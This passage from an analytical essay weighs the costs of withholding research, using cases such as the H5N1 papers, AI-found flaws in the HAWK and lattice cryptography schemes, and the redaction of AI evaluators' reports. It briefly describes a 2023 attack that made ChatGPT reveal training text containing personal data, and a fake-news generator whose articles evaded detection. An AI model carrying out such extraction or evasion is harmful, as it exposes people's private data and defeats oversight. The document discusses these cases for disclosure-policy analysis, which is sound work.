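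It is much harder to say how many infections or deaths an earlier release would have prevented. According to Chinese data cited by the Associated Press, the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 January and 30 January, which at a steady rate is roughly a four- to fivefold increase every nine days. But an earlier release could have slowed the spread only if laboratories had used the genome to make tests and officials had acted on the results.

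The authorities were also withholding other information. They stalled for at least two more weeks before giving the World Health Organization (WHO) detailed data on patients, and did not warn until 20 January that the virus spread between people. That warning probably mattered more than the genome to a government deciding whether to close schools or screen travellers. Many countries, including the United States, then waited weeks or months to respond despite having the genome, so an extra nine days might have made little difference to them.

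The effect on vaccines is also uncertain. Moderna could have begun designing its vaccine nine days earlier, but it still had to run trials and build up production, and either step could have kept the vaccine from being ready any sooner.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In the remaining case, supporters of the delay openly defended it on security grounds. H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but by January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people with confirmed infections (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012, *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission*). In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin each created a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

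In December 2011, a US advisory board on biosecurity, the NSABB, recommended publishing the general conclusions of both papers without the methods and mutations that would let others repeat the experiments. *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back. In March 2012, the board changed its mind. According to the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), Kawaoka's paper appeared on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June, roughly four and a half and six months after the board's first recommendation. The journals would have needed some of that time for ordinary review. Scudellari's *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* reported that Dutch export controls also held up Fouchier's paper.

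Fouchier and colleagues argued that withholding the details would weaken defences against a natural pandemic. If health officials knew which mutations to look for, they could respond more aggressively when one turned up in poultry. Vaccine makers could check whether their products worked against the most dangerous variants. Fouchier and colleagues said laboratories also needed the information for their own safety. From published papers, they had identified laboratories whose viruses might be only one to three mutations away from spreading through the air, so staff at those laboratories could have created such a virus without knowing it. They added that other virologists could do similar experiments anyway, because the methods were already public.

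The NSABB had accepted that the research was useful, but its members explained, in a statement that the National Academies reprinted, that they considered the potential harm from misuse unusually large. Once the world knew that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, it could prepare for a pandemic without knowing how to produce the adapted virus. The board's plan would still have given the details to selected scientists.

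Evans went further in defence of partial censorship in *Great Expectations*. He argued that a natural pandemic strain might carry different mutations from the laboratory ones, so watching for the latter could even be counterproductive. The promised benefits also required working surveillance systems and the political will to pay for them, which many countries lacked. He considered these benefits as contingent as the risk that somebody would use the research for an attack. This is a fair objection to counting every possible use of a paper as a benefit lost. It applies less to the benefit of warning laboratories, which could have acted on the information immediately.

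The plan to share the details selectively failed on practical grounds. Participants at a WHO meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system to give the information to everyone who needed it, across many countries, while keeping it secret from everyone else. Some also thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing parts. The participants preferred full publication, after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public.

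The NSABB then supported Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Most members now thought the papers would not enable misuse of the research in the near term, and that the data could help surveillance. They also worried that withholding the papers would damage international cooperation on flu. Some dissenters, including the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, felt the revisions had not removed their concerns, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

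The board's change of mind was partly due to a misunderstanding. Yong (2012), in *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, reported that for months the press and public believed the airborne viruses to be as deadly as wild bird flu, although ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air did not die. Fouchier said the board had also misunderstood this, because the first version of his paper was not clear enough. He did not feel free to correct the public's mistake while the journal and the board were reviewing the paper, so secrecy made the research look more dangerous and strengthened the apparent case for restricting it.

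The delay itself seems to have done little damage. Yong wrote that the research would continue "slowed only by a few months". Fouchier, who had opposed the restriction, said the time had been necessary to investigate the issue and explain it to the public. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, agreed. Meanwhile, the US government had introduced a policy to review this kind of research before a finished paper reached a journal.

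A separate pause in the experiments may have done more harm than the late publication of the two papers. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop certain H5N1 work for 60 days, but the pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. The pause restricted the research itself, so any harm from it was not caused by publishing the papers late.

A 2013 outbreak in Cambodia, which infected 26 people and killed 14, gives some idea of the harm permanent secrecy might have done. Investigators found viruses with some of the same genetic changes as the laboratory strains, and officials responded quickly in case a pandemic was starting. *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* reports that the quick response is thought to have sped up work on a possible vaccine by at least a month. It adds that nobody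 can prove the response prevented a pandemic, and investigators later found that the virus had not spread between people. Both papers had been public since mid-2012, so the delay did no harm here. If the board's original advice had stood, the investigators might not have recognised the mutations, unless their laboratory was among those allowed to see them.

It is equally hard to show that the delay protected anyone. No attack with such a virus followed publication, which suggests that an earlier release would not have caused one during those few months either. But the board had worried about a small risk of an enormous disaster, and the absence of an attack is only weak evidence against such a risk.

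### Which losses have the best evidence

The table ranks the five cases by how firmly the evidence connects a loss to the delay.

| Case | Delay | Evidence of a loss | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 7½ months | Measured growth in research after release | Studies measured the release, not the delay |
| Coronavirus genome | 9 days | Work on a vaccine began within days of release | No estimate of infections or deaths |
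| AlphaFold 3 code | 6 months | Several groups rebuilt the program | Some would have rebuilt it anyway |
| Lorcainide trial | 13 years | Nine deaths against one, unpublished | Doctors ignored similar warnings |
| H5N1 papers | 4½ to 6 months | No specific loss identified | The main finding was already public |

Lorcainide ranks low on the list even though it is a standard example of the harm that unpublished trials can do. Its thirteen-year delay was by far the longest, but how much harm it did depends on whether doctors or regulators would have heeded the trial's results. The coronavirus genome ranks higher despite a delay of only nine days, because laboratories were waiting for it and used it as soon as they could.

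The cases would rank quite differently by the possible size of the loss than by the strength of the evidence. AlphaFold 2 has the best evidence partly because its effects show up in papers, which economists can count. Late publication of the lorcainide trial and the coronavirus genome could have led to deaths, but nobody can identify the patients who would have survived if the information had come earlier.

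The motives for late publication had little in common. DeepMind was preparing a paper in one case and protecting a business in the other. Journal editors found a small heart trial uninteresting, Chinese officials wanted to control information about an outbreak, and the American board feared a biological attack. In each case, the loss arose because someone who could have used the result did not have it.

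## What secrecy costs defenders and outside reviewers

Withholding a result to prevent harm can also cause harm. Fouchier and his colleagues warned that laboratory staff who didn't know which bird flu mutations were dangerous might create a dangerous virus by accident. Similarly, if AI researchers work out how to imitate a voice well enough to fool a bank, secrecy may slow down fraudsters, but it also keeps the method from engineers who would have used it to build a detector. Secrecy also prevents outside reviewers from finding any mistakes in the research.

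The opportunity cost of withholding a paper includes what defenders would have gained from it, so the security case for secrecy depends on whether attackers would have gained more.

### What decides whether attackers or defenders gain more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out the factors that decide whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote after OpenAI had initially withheld the full GPT-2. Critics of that decision were borrowing arguments from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments held for AI.

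Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have discovered the same knowledge themselves or got it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this by the most capable attacker. A government that runs disinformation campaigns might well have worked out a new way to generate text on its own, but many smaller groups would not have.

They also reject the common excuse for publishing that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Any laboratory could say this about almost any paper, so they tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The excuse doesn't justify secrecy either, because if every laboratory withholds such results, the second discoverer will withhold them too.

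Attackers must also be able to use what they read. A paper may contain everything an attack requires, or it may be useless without expensive equipment and years of experience. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who these people are depends on what the laboratory releases. A new insight mainly helps highly skilled groups, which can write their own code from it. Code helps less skilled groups, and trained weights help those who could not have paid for the training.

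Defenders, too, gain less from a paper if they would have had the knowledge anyway. A paper helps Facebook less than it helps a small company, because Facebook's many AI researchers would probably have had the idea themselves. A warning is also redundant when everyone can already see how criminals might misuse a technology. It is more valuable when a system has many hidden flaws and nobody knows which one an attacker will find.

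Even with the knowledge, defenders are no safer unless somebody works on a fix, a fix is possible, and it reaches the people at risk at a tolerable cost. Shevlane and Dafoe's examples show how much this varies:

| Published knowledge | Can defenders fix the problem? | How does the fix reach people? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in popular software | Usually, often within weeks | Through automatic updates |
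| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only by giving up the master-key system | Someone changes the locks, building by building |
| How to enrich uranium for a bomb | No adequate defence exists | There is no fix to distribute |
| How to imitate a person's voice | Partly, with software that detects fakes | Phone companies screen calls, or people stop trusting voices |

In 2003, a computer-security researcher published a way to exploit a flaw in master-key lock systems, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Publishing a flaw in computer security usually led to a quick repair, but he had to admit that the only complete remedy for this flaw was to replace the master-key system.

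### Why openness may protect less in AI than in software

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much AI misuse is closer to the master-key problem than to a software flaw. AI can do things that people had assumed only a human could do, so it can exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. That habit is useful and deeply ingrained, and a software update cannot remove it.

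Some researchers reply that publishing a method helps others build software that detects its use. Shevlane and Dafoe see two difficulties. First, attackers can train their system to evade a detector, especially if the detector is public. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, so that researchers could learn to recognise such text. When the team used its detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could first train on many of them. Second, even a good detector may be impractical. To catch the fake chief executive, a phone company might have had to monitor everyone's calls and would have flagged some genuine ones.

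They tentatively conclude that publication harms security on balance in "a significant fraction" of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They don't estimate the fraction. Their reasoning is strongest for systems that imitate people and weaker where one company can fix a problem for all its users.

Shevlane and Dafoe also warn that their framework should be only one input to a decision about publishing, because it deals with deliberate misuse and leaves out every benefit of publication unrelated to security. Those benefits include economic growth, scientific progress, international cooperation and public oversight of research. A method for imitating voices might help fraudsters more than banks and still be worth publishing because it helps people who have lost their speech, so someone who used the framework alone would restrict too much.

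### The HAWK signature scheme

By 2026, AI models were finding flaws in software and cryptography. Defenders can often do more about such flaws than about a fake voice. One of the flaws was in HAWK, a scheme for digitally signing messages and software updates. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use if someone builds a large enough one.

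The American standards agency NIST asked for new digital signature schemes in 2022 and publishes the proposals so that anyone can look for flaws before companies rely on them. One proposal, HAWK, was among the nine that reached the third round in May 2026, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a weakness that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in HAWK, a cryptographic scheme. The model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, and the researcher supervising it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The attack halved the effective strength of HAWK's keys. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security.

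Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. It published the attack on 28 July, with working code for a small test version, and announced it on NIST's public mailing list. A cryptographer replied within about five hours that the result checked out, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). The HAWK team withdrew the scheme the next morning, about 17 hours after the announcement. According to The Hacker News (2026), the team explained that simple fixes such as doubling the keys would make HAWK uncompetitive. The designers had more than 17 hours to reach this decision, since they had known about the attack for weeks and had helped to verify it.

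Almost every factor favoured publication. HAWK was only a candidate, so criminals had no systems to attack. The remedy was to drop it from the competition, which did not harm users. Secrecy probably wouldn't have kept the weakness hidden for long either. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* describes a second attack on HAWK. Hengyi Luo said OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced this attack with little human guidance. It was weaker and used a different mathematical method, but its preprint is dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement.

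If Anthropic had kept its findings secret, NIST and outside cryptographers would have kept evaluating HAWK after it no longer merited consideration. In the worst case, NIST would have made HAWK a standard, and companies would have had to replace it in their products later. That seems unlikely, given the second attack and NIST's earlier request for closer study of the assumption that both attacks undermined. More probably, experts would have lost some months of their time.

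Anthropic's discovery also depended on earlier published research. In 2025, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles proved that a particular mathematical property would make a scheme like HAWK easier to attack, but did not know how to apply this to HAWK. Claude Mythos Preview read the published literature and found the property. If van Gent and Pulles had withheld their proof because it might help an attacker, NIST might have learned of the weakness much later.

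But a published result protects people only if someone checks it. Checking the HAWK attack was fairly easy because anyone could run it on the test version from start to finish. In the same release, Anthropic published an attack on a deliberately weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Nobody can run that attack in full because it would take far too much data. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right.

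On NIST's mailing list, cryptographer Daniel Apon, who had confirmed the HAWK result, called for a shared standard for judging such claims, because AI will otherwise produce more of them than people can review. Fellow cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen wanted every claim to come with a proof that a computer can check or a working demonstration on a smaller target. Without such a standard, an important warning could go unnoticed among the many papers, and publishing it would then help defenders less.

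### The lattice results

HAWK was an easy case because nobody was using it. Anthropic's next major cryptography results concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that organisations were already adopting. NIST approved them to replace encryption and signatures that a quantum computer could break. Their security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions.

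On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum computing attack on some of these lattice problems. The attack is faster than older ones only when the keys are very large. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day by outside experts, found that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the older ones against the standards as people use them, and that even the older attacks are far beyond practical reach.

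The panel was newly formed and had 21 members, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). On 1 December, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explained the findings for people who run systems that use these standards. On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

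As with HAWK, some of the preparation took place before the public announcement. Anthropic had shared the results with several members of the panel on 16 November, so they had two weeks to study them. Anthropic could therefore publish the worrying result together with an independent assessment of how serious it was. Rumours of a "bombshell" breakthrough in encryption had been circulating for days, and the panel could answer them with specifics. Two days later, US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, but did not say which cryptography was affected. Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people were panicking for lack of solid information.

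Defenders can act on the warning even though attackers can't use the lattice attack. The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level that each application can support. It also recommended combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems that let engineers replace a scheme quickly. It urged NIST to standardise more alternatives, even less efficient ones. Anthropic said the results had lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that both standards use.

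According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate*, most organisations would need years to change their cryptography, and some devices can never be updated. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, a slow and costly fix weakens the case for publication, because attackers can exploit the flaw while defenders are still repairing it. That is true of an attack that works now, but if an attack might work in ten years, a slow fix is a reason to publish early, because defenders need the time.

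However, early publication is risky because it lets both university cryptographers and hostile governments work on the attack. The panel expects other researchers to improve it soon, and nobody knows whether an improved version would threaten the standards. The panel still welcomed research of this kind, provided the laboratories disclose it responsibly. That position seems right for an attack so far from practical use, but the argument for publishing would be weaker if a well-funded agency could complete the attack in a year.

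Anthropic also reported that it had failed to find a better way for an ordinary computer to attack any mainstream lattice system, or a better quantum attack on systems built on unstructured lattices. Those systems are less efficient than the kind in NIST's two standards but may offer attackers fewer openings. Other results in the release strengthened the theory behind these systems. The panel took all this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure.

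Failed attacks are unusually safe to publish, since they help defenders decide which systems to trust and give attackers little beyond a list of approaches to avoid. They are also easy to leave unpublished. The panel asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Effort matters because resisting an attack that used a million dollars' worth of computing is much stronger evidence of security than resisting one that lasted an afternoon.

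HAWK and the lattice results make openness look safer than it may be in general. Anthropic published both because it had concluded that neither endangered a system in use. These cases show how defenders benefit when publication is relatively safe, but they can't show that publishing a more dangerous result would be as beneficial.

### A blocked paper about ChatGPT

Sherwood News reported that DeepMind had withheld research on OpenAI's models, which staff said included a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. Publishing a vulnerability in a chatbot should usually be easier to justify than publishing a way to imitate voices. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls, so once it has a fix, it can protect all users at once.

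DeepMind researchers had already taken part in such a disclosure in 2023, when they and colleagues elsewhere discovered that they could make ChatGPT reveal some of its training text, which sometimes included personal information. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published later that year, once they believed it was safe. They argued that publication would warn other developers not to use language models for privacy-sensitive purposes without strong safeguards.

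How much blocking the paper hurt defenders depends on whether DeepMind privately told OpenAI about the problem. If it did, OpenAI could have protected ChatGPT's users without the paper being published. But other developers would still not have known to check their own models, and customers could not have considered the weakness when choosing a product. If DeepMind told nobody, ChatGPT's users remained exposed, and the next person to notice the problem might have been an attacker.

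Security concerns could have justified removing details from the paper, but not blocking all of it. Developers cannot fully repair some weaknesses in language models, and a detailed description of one would help attackers for as long as the weakness lasted. The commercial motive that staff described would better explain the block, since DeepMind also withheld results that were unflattering to Google's own models. Without the paper, outsiders cannot judge how serious the vulnerabilities were.

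### Who decides what evaluators may publish

AI companies increasingly invite outside organisations to test their models for dangerous abilities and faulty safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

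Both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The negotiations concerned evaluators who would work inside the companies. These evaluators can learn more than an outsider who only types questions into a finished product, but they may also see how a company trains its models, and the companies feared they would take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

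The companies' positions seem to have shifted during the talks. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports from firms that are still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied wanting the power to approve entire reports. Its usual practice is to cut confidential details, and evaluators can tell readers when the cuts are large. At least some laboratories have accepted much looser terms. Reuters also saw a contract stating that the laboratories already using it let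 evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

The fear of leaks is reasonable. Staff already carry methods between companies when they change jobs, and an evaluator who visits several laboratories could spread them faster. If companies had no protection, they might keep evaluators out, and the public would learn less than it does from a lightly redacted report. But trade secrets and safety information overlap. For example, how a company trained a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best explanation of why the model behaves dangerously. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

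When companies can edit evaluators' reports, even the honest reports can lose credibility. Suppose 30 of 100 models have a serious problem, and evaluators find every one. If the evaluators can publish freely, readers can trust any report that mentions no problem. But if companies get half of the serious problems removed, and readers can't see the cuts, 85 reports will mention no problem and 15 of them, or 18%, will be wrong. This also hurts the developers of the 70 sound models, because readers can't tell their reports from the other 15.

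Marking the cuts helps, but less than it might seem. Suppose companies also remove harmless trade secrets from half of the reports on sound models. Readers then see 35 reports that show no problems and have no cuts, which they can trust completely. They also see 50 reports that show no problems but have marked cuts, and 15 of these, or 30%, conceal a serious problem. Since 30% of all the models had a serious problem, readers can't use a report of this second kind to judge whether its model is more or less likely than average to have one. If evaluators could state whether the missing passages affected their conclusions, the reports would regain much of their value without revealing the secrets.

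### What outsiders can learn from a closed model

Few researchers will ever work at an AI company, so most have to study AI models through the companies' products. A paper might tell them how a model works, but more than half of the AI unicorns that Ioannidis's team examined had never published one that met the study's criteria.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, asked what a researcher can conclude from experiments on such a product. They compared closed models, which take in text and return text by an undisclosed process, with open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. Their main conclusions were:

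| What a researcher wants to establish | With a closed model | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do a task at all | Yes | Yes |
| How well the model performs | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Whether one model is better than another | Only if the version stays fixed and the role of any added software is clear | Yes |
| What happens inside the model to produce an answer | No | Sometimes, but it may take training data or code as well |

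Outsiders cannot inspect Claude Mythos Preview, but they can run the attack it found on HAWK and see that it works. Anthropic's account of how the model found the attack is much harder to check. A cryptographer cannot repeat the 60 hours of work to learn whether the model would succeed again, or how much the result depended on the researcher's guidance. Anthropic did publish some of its researchers' prompts and part of the model's reasoning for the AES result, which helps, but the company chose which of its records to release.

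A conclusion about a closed model can fail when the model is updated under the same name. Researchers asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. Performance differed by as much as 60% between versions with the same name. A conclusion about "GPT-4" based on tests in March would have misled readers who used the model in June.

Outsiders also could not establish why the results had changed. OpenAI might have retrained the model, altered the hidden instructions that accompany each question, or added a filter to the answers. If retraining had damaged the model's arithmetic, other developers would want to know how to avoid the same mistake, but they would learn little about language models in general from a change to the instructions. Outsiders cannot now find out for GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has retired both versions.

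Medical diagnosis is a more serious example. A doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis also needs to know how confident the model is. Most methods for estimating this use the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. A fully closed model returns only text. The doctor can ask for a percentage, but the model generates that figure as text rather than reading it directly from its probabilities, so the two may not match. A hospital that relied on such figures could wrongly believe it had measured the risk of error.

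Restricting researchers to a model's text output can also make closed models look better than they are. To test whether a model has learned grammar, researchers prefer to compare the probabilities it assigns to a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one. With a closed model, they have to ask it which sentence is correct. This also tests how well the model answers questions, which large commercial products tend to excel at. The results could therefore favour a closed model even if its grasp of grammar were no better than an open model's.

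Michaelov and colleagues recommend that researchers use open-weight models whenever possible. However, the most capable models are often closed, and a finding about a weaker model may not apply to them. Michaelov and colleagues answer that researchers should not take reports of a closed model's superiority at face value, because the comparisons have the same weaknesses. This is fair for small differences in benchmark scores, but less convincing for large ones. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, so the model that found it was clearly unusually capable, even without a careful comparison. People who study the dangers of the strongest models can't simply switch to weaker ones.

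Michaelov and colleagues make an exception for research on how products affect the people who use them. Hundreds of millions of people talk to closed models, so a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot misleads its users should test the one they use. A single harmful answer shows that the product can give one, but not how often it does.

Companies could remove some of these obstacles without releasing their weights. They could let researchers choose an exact version of a model, promise to keep it available for a reasonable period, and disclose the hidden instructions and other software around it. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that offered these guarantees about versions, and they named Anthropic's Claude as one of the few closed models with even part of its hidden instructions public. Publishing the instructions would do a company little harm compared with publishing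 how it trained the model, and it would let outsiders rule out at least one explanation when the model's behaviour changed.

Even a model with open weights may score well on a test either because it learned to solve that kind of problem or because it saw the questions and answers during training. Researchers can't reliably tell which unless they can search the training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep private. A few projects, including Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, also publish their data and training code. Outsiders can check claims about these models most thoroughly, although they are far less capable than the models that companies sell.

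## Weighing lost benefits against avoided harms

Even a laboratory that knows exactly what outsiders would lose if it withheld a result still has to decide whether the protection is worth the loss. Let H be the harm that misuse of the result would cause, Δp the amount by which a restriction lowers the probability of that harm, and L the expected loss of benefits. The restriction is worthwhile if:

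Δp × H > L

Δp, the reduction in the probability of harm, is easy to overestimate. Suppose the chance of a major bank fraud is 5% if a laboratory publishes a paper on its voice imitator and 4% if it doesn't, because criminals have other tools. Withholding the paper then lowers the chance by one percentage point, not five. And if an embargo only delays the same fraud by six months, it achieves almost nothing unless the banks use that time to prepare.

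### The break-even probability

Dividing L by H gives the break-even probability, the smallest reduction in the chance of harm that justifies a restriction. In the earlier example, a six-month embargo cost the public an expected $36.9 million. If misuse of the method would do $10 billion of harm, the break-even probability is 0.37 percentage points. A reviewer who thinks the embargo would lower the chance of harm from 2% to 1.5% should therefore impose it. The reviewer needs to know only whether the reduction is more than 0.37 points, not its exact size.

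That is a low threshold for a paper known to be dangerous, but reviewers rarely know this. Suppose they delay 50 papers, only one of which is dangerous. At $36.9 million per delay, the total cost is about $1.85 billion. To justify that cost, delaying the dangerous paper would have to lower the chance of harm by about 18 percentage points.

| Harm from misuse | Break-even if reviewers delay only the dangerous paper | Break-even if they delay 50 papers to catch it |
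|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3.7 points | Never worthwhile |
| $10 billion | 0.37 points | 18 points |
| $100 billion | 0.037 points | 1.8 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.0037 points | 0.18 points |

Most papers are worth far less than the method in this example. If delaying each of the 49 harmless papers cost only $1 million, the break-even probability for a $10 billion harm would be about 0.9 points. Little is lost when a minor paper is delayed by mistake, so reviewers should take the most care to avoid wrongly delaying important ones.

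The calculation is least useful for the largest harms. A reduction of 0.0037 percentage points is about one chance in 27,000, and nobody can reliably tell whether withholding a paper would lower a risk by that much. A reviewer who can imagine a trillion-dollar disaster could therefore justify restricting almost anything. The American biosecurity board faced this difficulty with the bird-flu papers.

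### How rediscovery changes the protection

If someone else publishes the same result during an embargo, the public and attackers both gain access to it early, so the embargo withholds fewer benefits and prevents less harm.

Suppose that each month in which the method is public before defenders are ready adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a $10 billion harm. Each month of secrecy then prevents an expected $20 million of harm. If no one else can rediscover the method, a six-month embargo prevents $120 million of expected harm and costs $60 million. If there is a 20% chance each month that someone rediscovers it, the secret lasts 3.69 months on average, so the embargo prevents about $74 million of harm and costs $36.9 million. The embargo is still worthwhile, but its net benefit falls from $60 million to about $37 million.

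The answer can change if defenders need the whole six months. Suppose six months of unbroken secrecy would lower the chance of harm by one percentage point, worth $100 million, but any earlier publication would let the attack go ahead. The chance that the secret lasts into the sixth month is only 33%, so the protection is worth about $33 million, less than the embargo's expected cost of $36.9 million. With no chance of rediscovery, the embargo would be well worth imposing, since it would provide the full $100 million benefit at a cost of $60 million.

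Restriction does worst when attackers rediscover the result and tell nobody, because the public then loses the full $60 million and gets no protection.

### Publication cannot be undone

During the dispute over GPT-2, the law professor Rebecca Crootof pointed out that a laboratory can always publish research later but can never take it back (*Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, 2019). This seems to favour withholding, because nobody can predict all the ways people will misuse AI.

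The argument for delay is strong when reviewers can use the time to learn something. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 1% chance that its method would lead to a $10 billion harm, so publishing today carries an expected harm of $100 million. If reviewers have a 60% chance of recognising the danger within six months, the review prevents $60 million of expected harm at a cost of $36.9 million. If they have only a 30% chance, it prevents $30 million and isn't worth the delay. A laboratory that delayed the paper for six months without a review would learn nothing and face the same decision again.

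But some losses from withholding are permanent too, and people may be slow to reverse a decision to keep something secret, as GCHQ was with public-key cryptography. Crootof warned that a strong precautionary rule could become paralysing and hold back useful technology, and she included opportunity costs among the factors researchers should weigh.

She also worried that politics and markets favour immediate, concrete benefits over distant, diffuse risks. This is a reasonable worry about a company with a product to sell, but the benefits of later research are also distant and diffuse. An official who approves a paper that leads to a disaster can expect an inquiry, while nobody will blame an official for blocking a paper that would have led to a new drug. Whether decision-makers are likely to be too bold or too cautious therefore depends on who they are.

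### One paper or a rule for the whole field

People who favour publishing a risky paper often argue that it adds almost no risk, because another group may be about to publish the same thing or earlier papers may already contain most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject both arguments and prefer their rule for the whole field.

Suppose ten laboratories have found the same dangerous method. If any publishes, the public gains $60 million in benefits over the next six months, but the chance of a $10 billion harm rises by two percentage points, an expected harm of $200 million, so all ten should stay silent. But if each laboratory thinks that each of the others has a 20% chance of publishing, it estimates only a 13% chance that the other nine will all stay silent. Its own silence would then prevent only $27 million of expected harm and cost the public $8 million in expected benefits.

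On those figures, withholding is still the better choice, because a rival's publication would restore the lost benefits as well as end the protection. But a laboratory that withholds its work loses the credit, and perhaps the best recruits, if a rival publishes first. Each laboratory may decide that a 13% chance of making a difference doesn't justify that risk, and then all of them publish. A shared rule would prevent this.

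One laboratory's decision can also influence others. Crootof describes several cases from the months after OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a fake-news generator, decided not to release its large version, partly because of OpenAI's argument. The programmer Connor Leahy independently reproduced the full GPT-2 and planned to release it, but changed his mind to help establish a norm. However, Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that withholding was futile. These cases concern trained models, but researchers could also imitate one another's decisions about papers.

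The marginal view is strongest when earlier papers are already in print. No rule can recall them, and if they give attackers nearly everything they need, withholding one more detail protects very little. Fouchier's group made this argument about its bird-flu experiments. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude it from the decision, which seems to go too far. What attackers can already read helps determine Δp, and ignoring it would mean giving up the benefits of publication for little protection. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule makes more sense for papers that rivals have not yet published, because the rivals can still decide to withhold them.

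Attacks that need several methods are harder to judge. If an attack needs five methods and researchers have published none of them, the first four papers give an attacker nothing usable. Publishing those four and withholding the fifth would give the same protection as withholding all five, while giving up much less of the research's benefit. But somebody has to notice that the fifth paper completes the set, and its author has to accept a restriction that didn't apply to the other four.

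Anyone weighing a publication rule for the whole field has to count the benefits lost across the field, including those lost by delaying harmless papers. Narrower rules sacrifice fewer of these benefits. Shevlane and Dafoe note that risks could differ greatly between kinds of AI, such as a lie detector, a robotic soldier and a program that poses as a human on a dating app. They therefore suggest that the field should be ready to judge a particular line of research on its merits.

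### Why reasonable people disagree

The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, a 2018 set of principles, supports both sides of the dispute. One principle is to restrict publication when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety. Another is to keep AI research open and accessible to all. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) uses this conflict to examine why researchers disagree about publication.

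Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most disagreements over restricting publication come from different beliefs about the risks, how well restriction works, and what the field will need in future. Some people, though, value openness for its own sake and would reject almost any restriction.

Beliefs about risk affect estimates of the harm from both publishing and withholding research. Someone who mainly fears criminals will expect publishing to do a lot of harm, while someone who fears that secrecy will leave AI under the control of a few rich companies and countries will count that danger as a harm of withholding.

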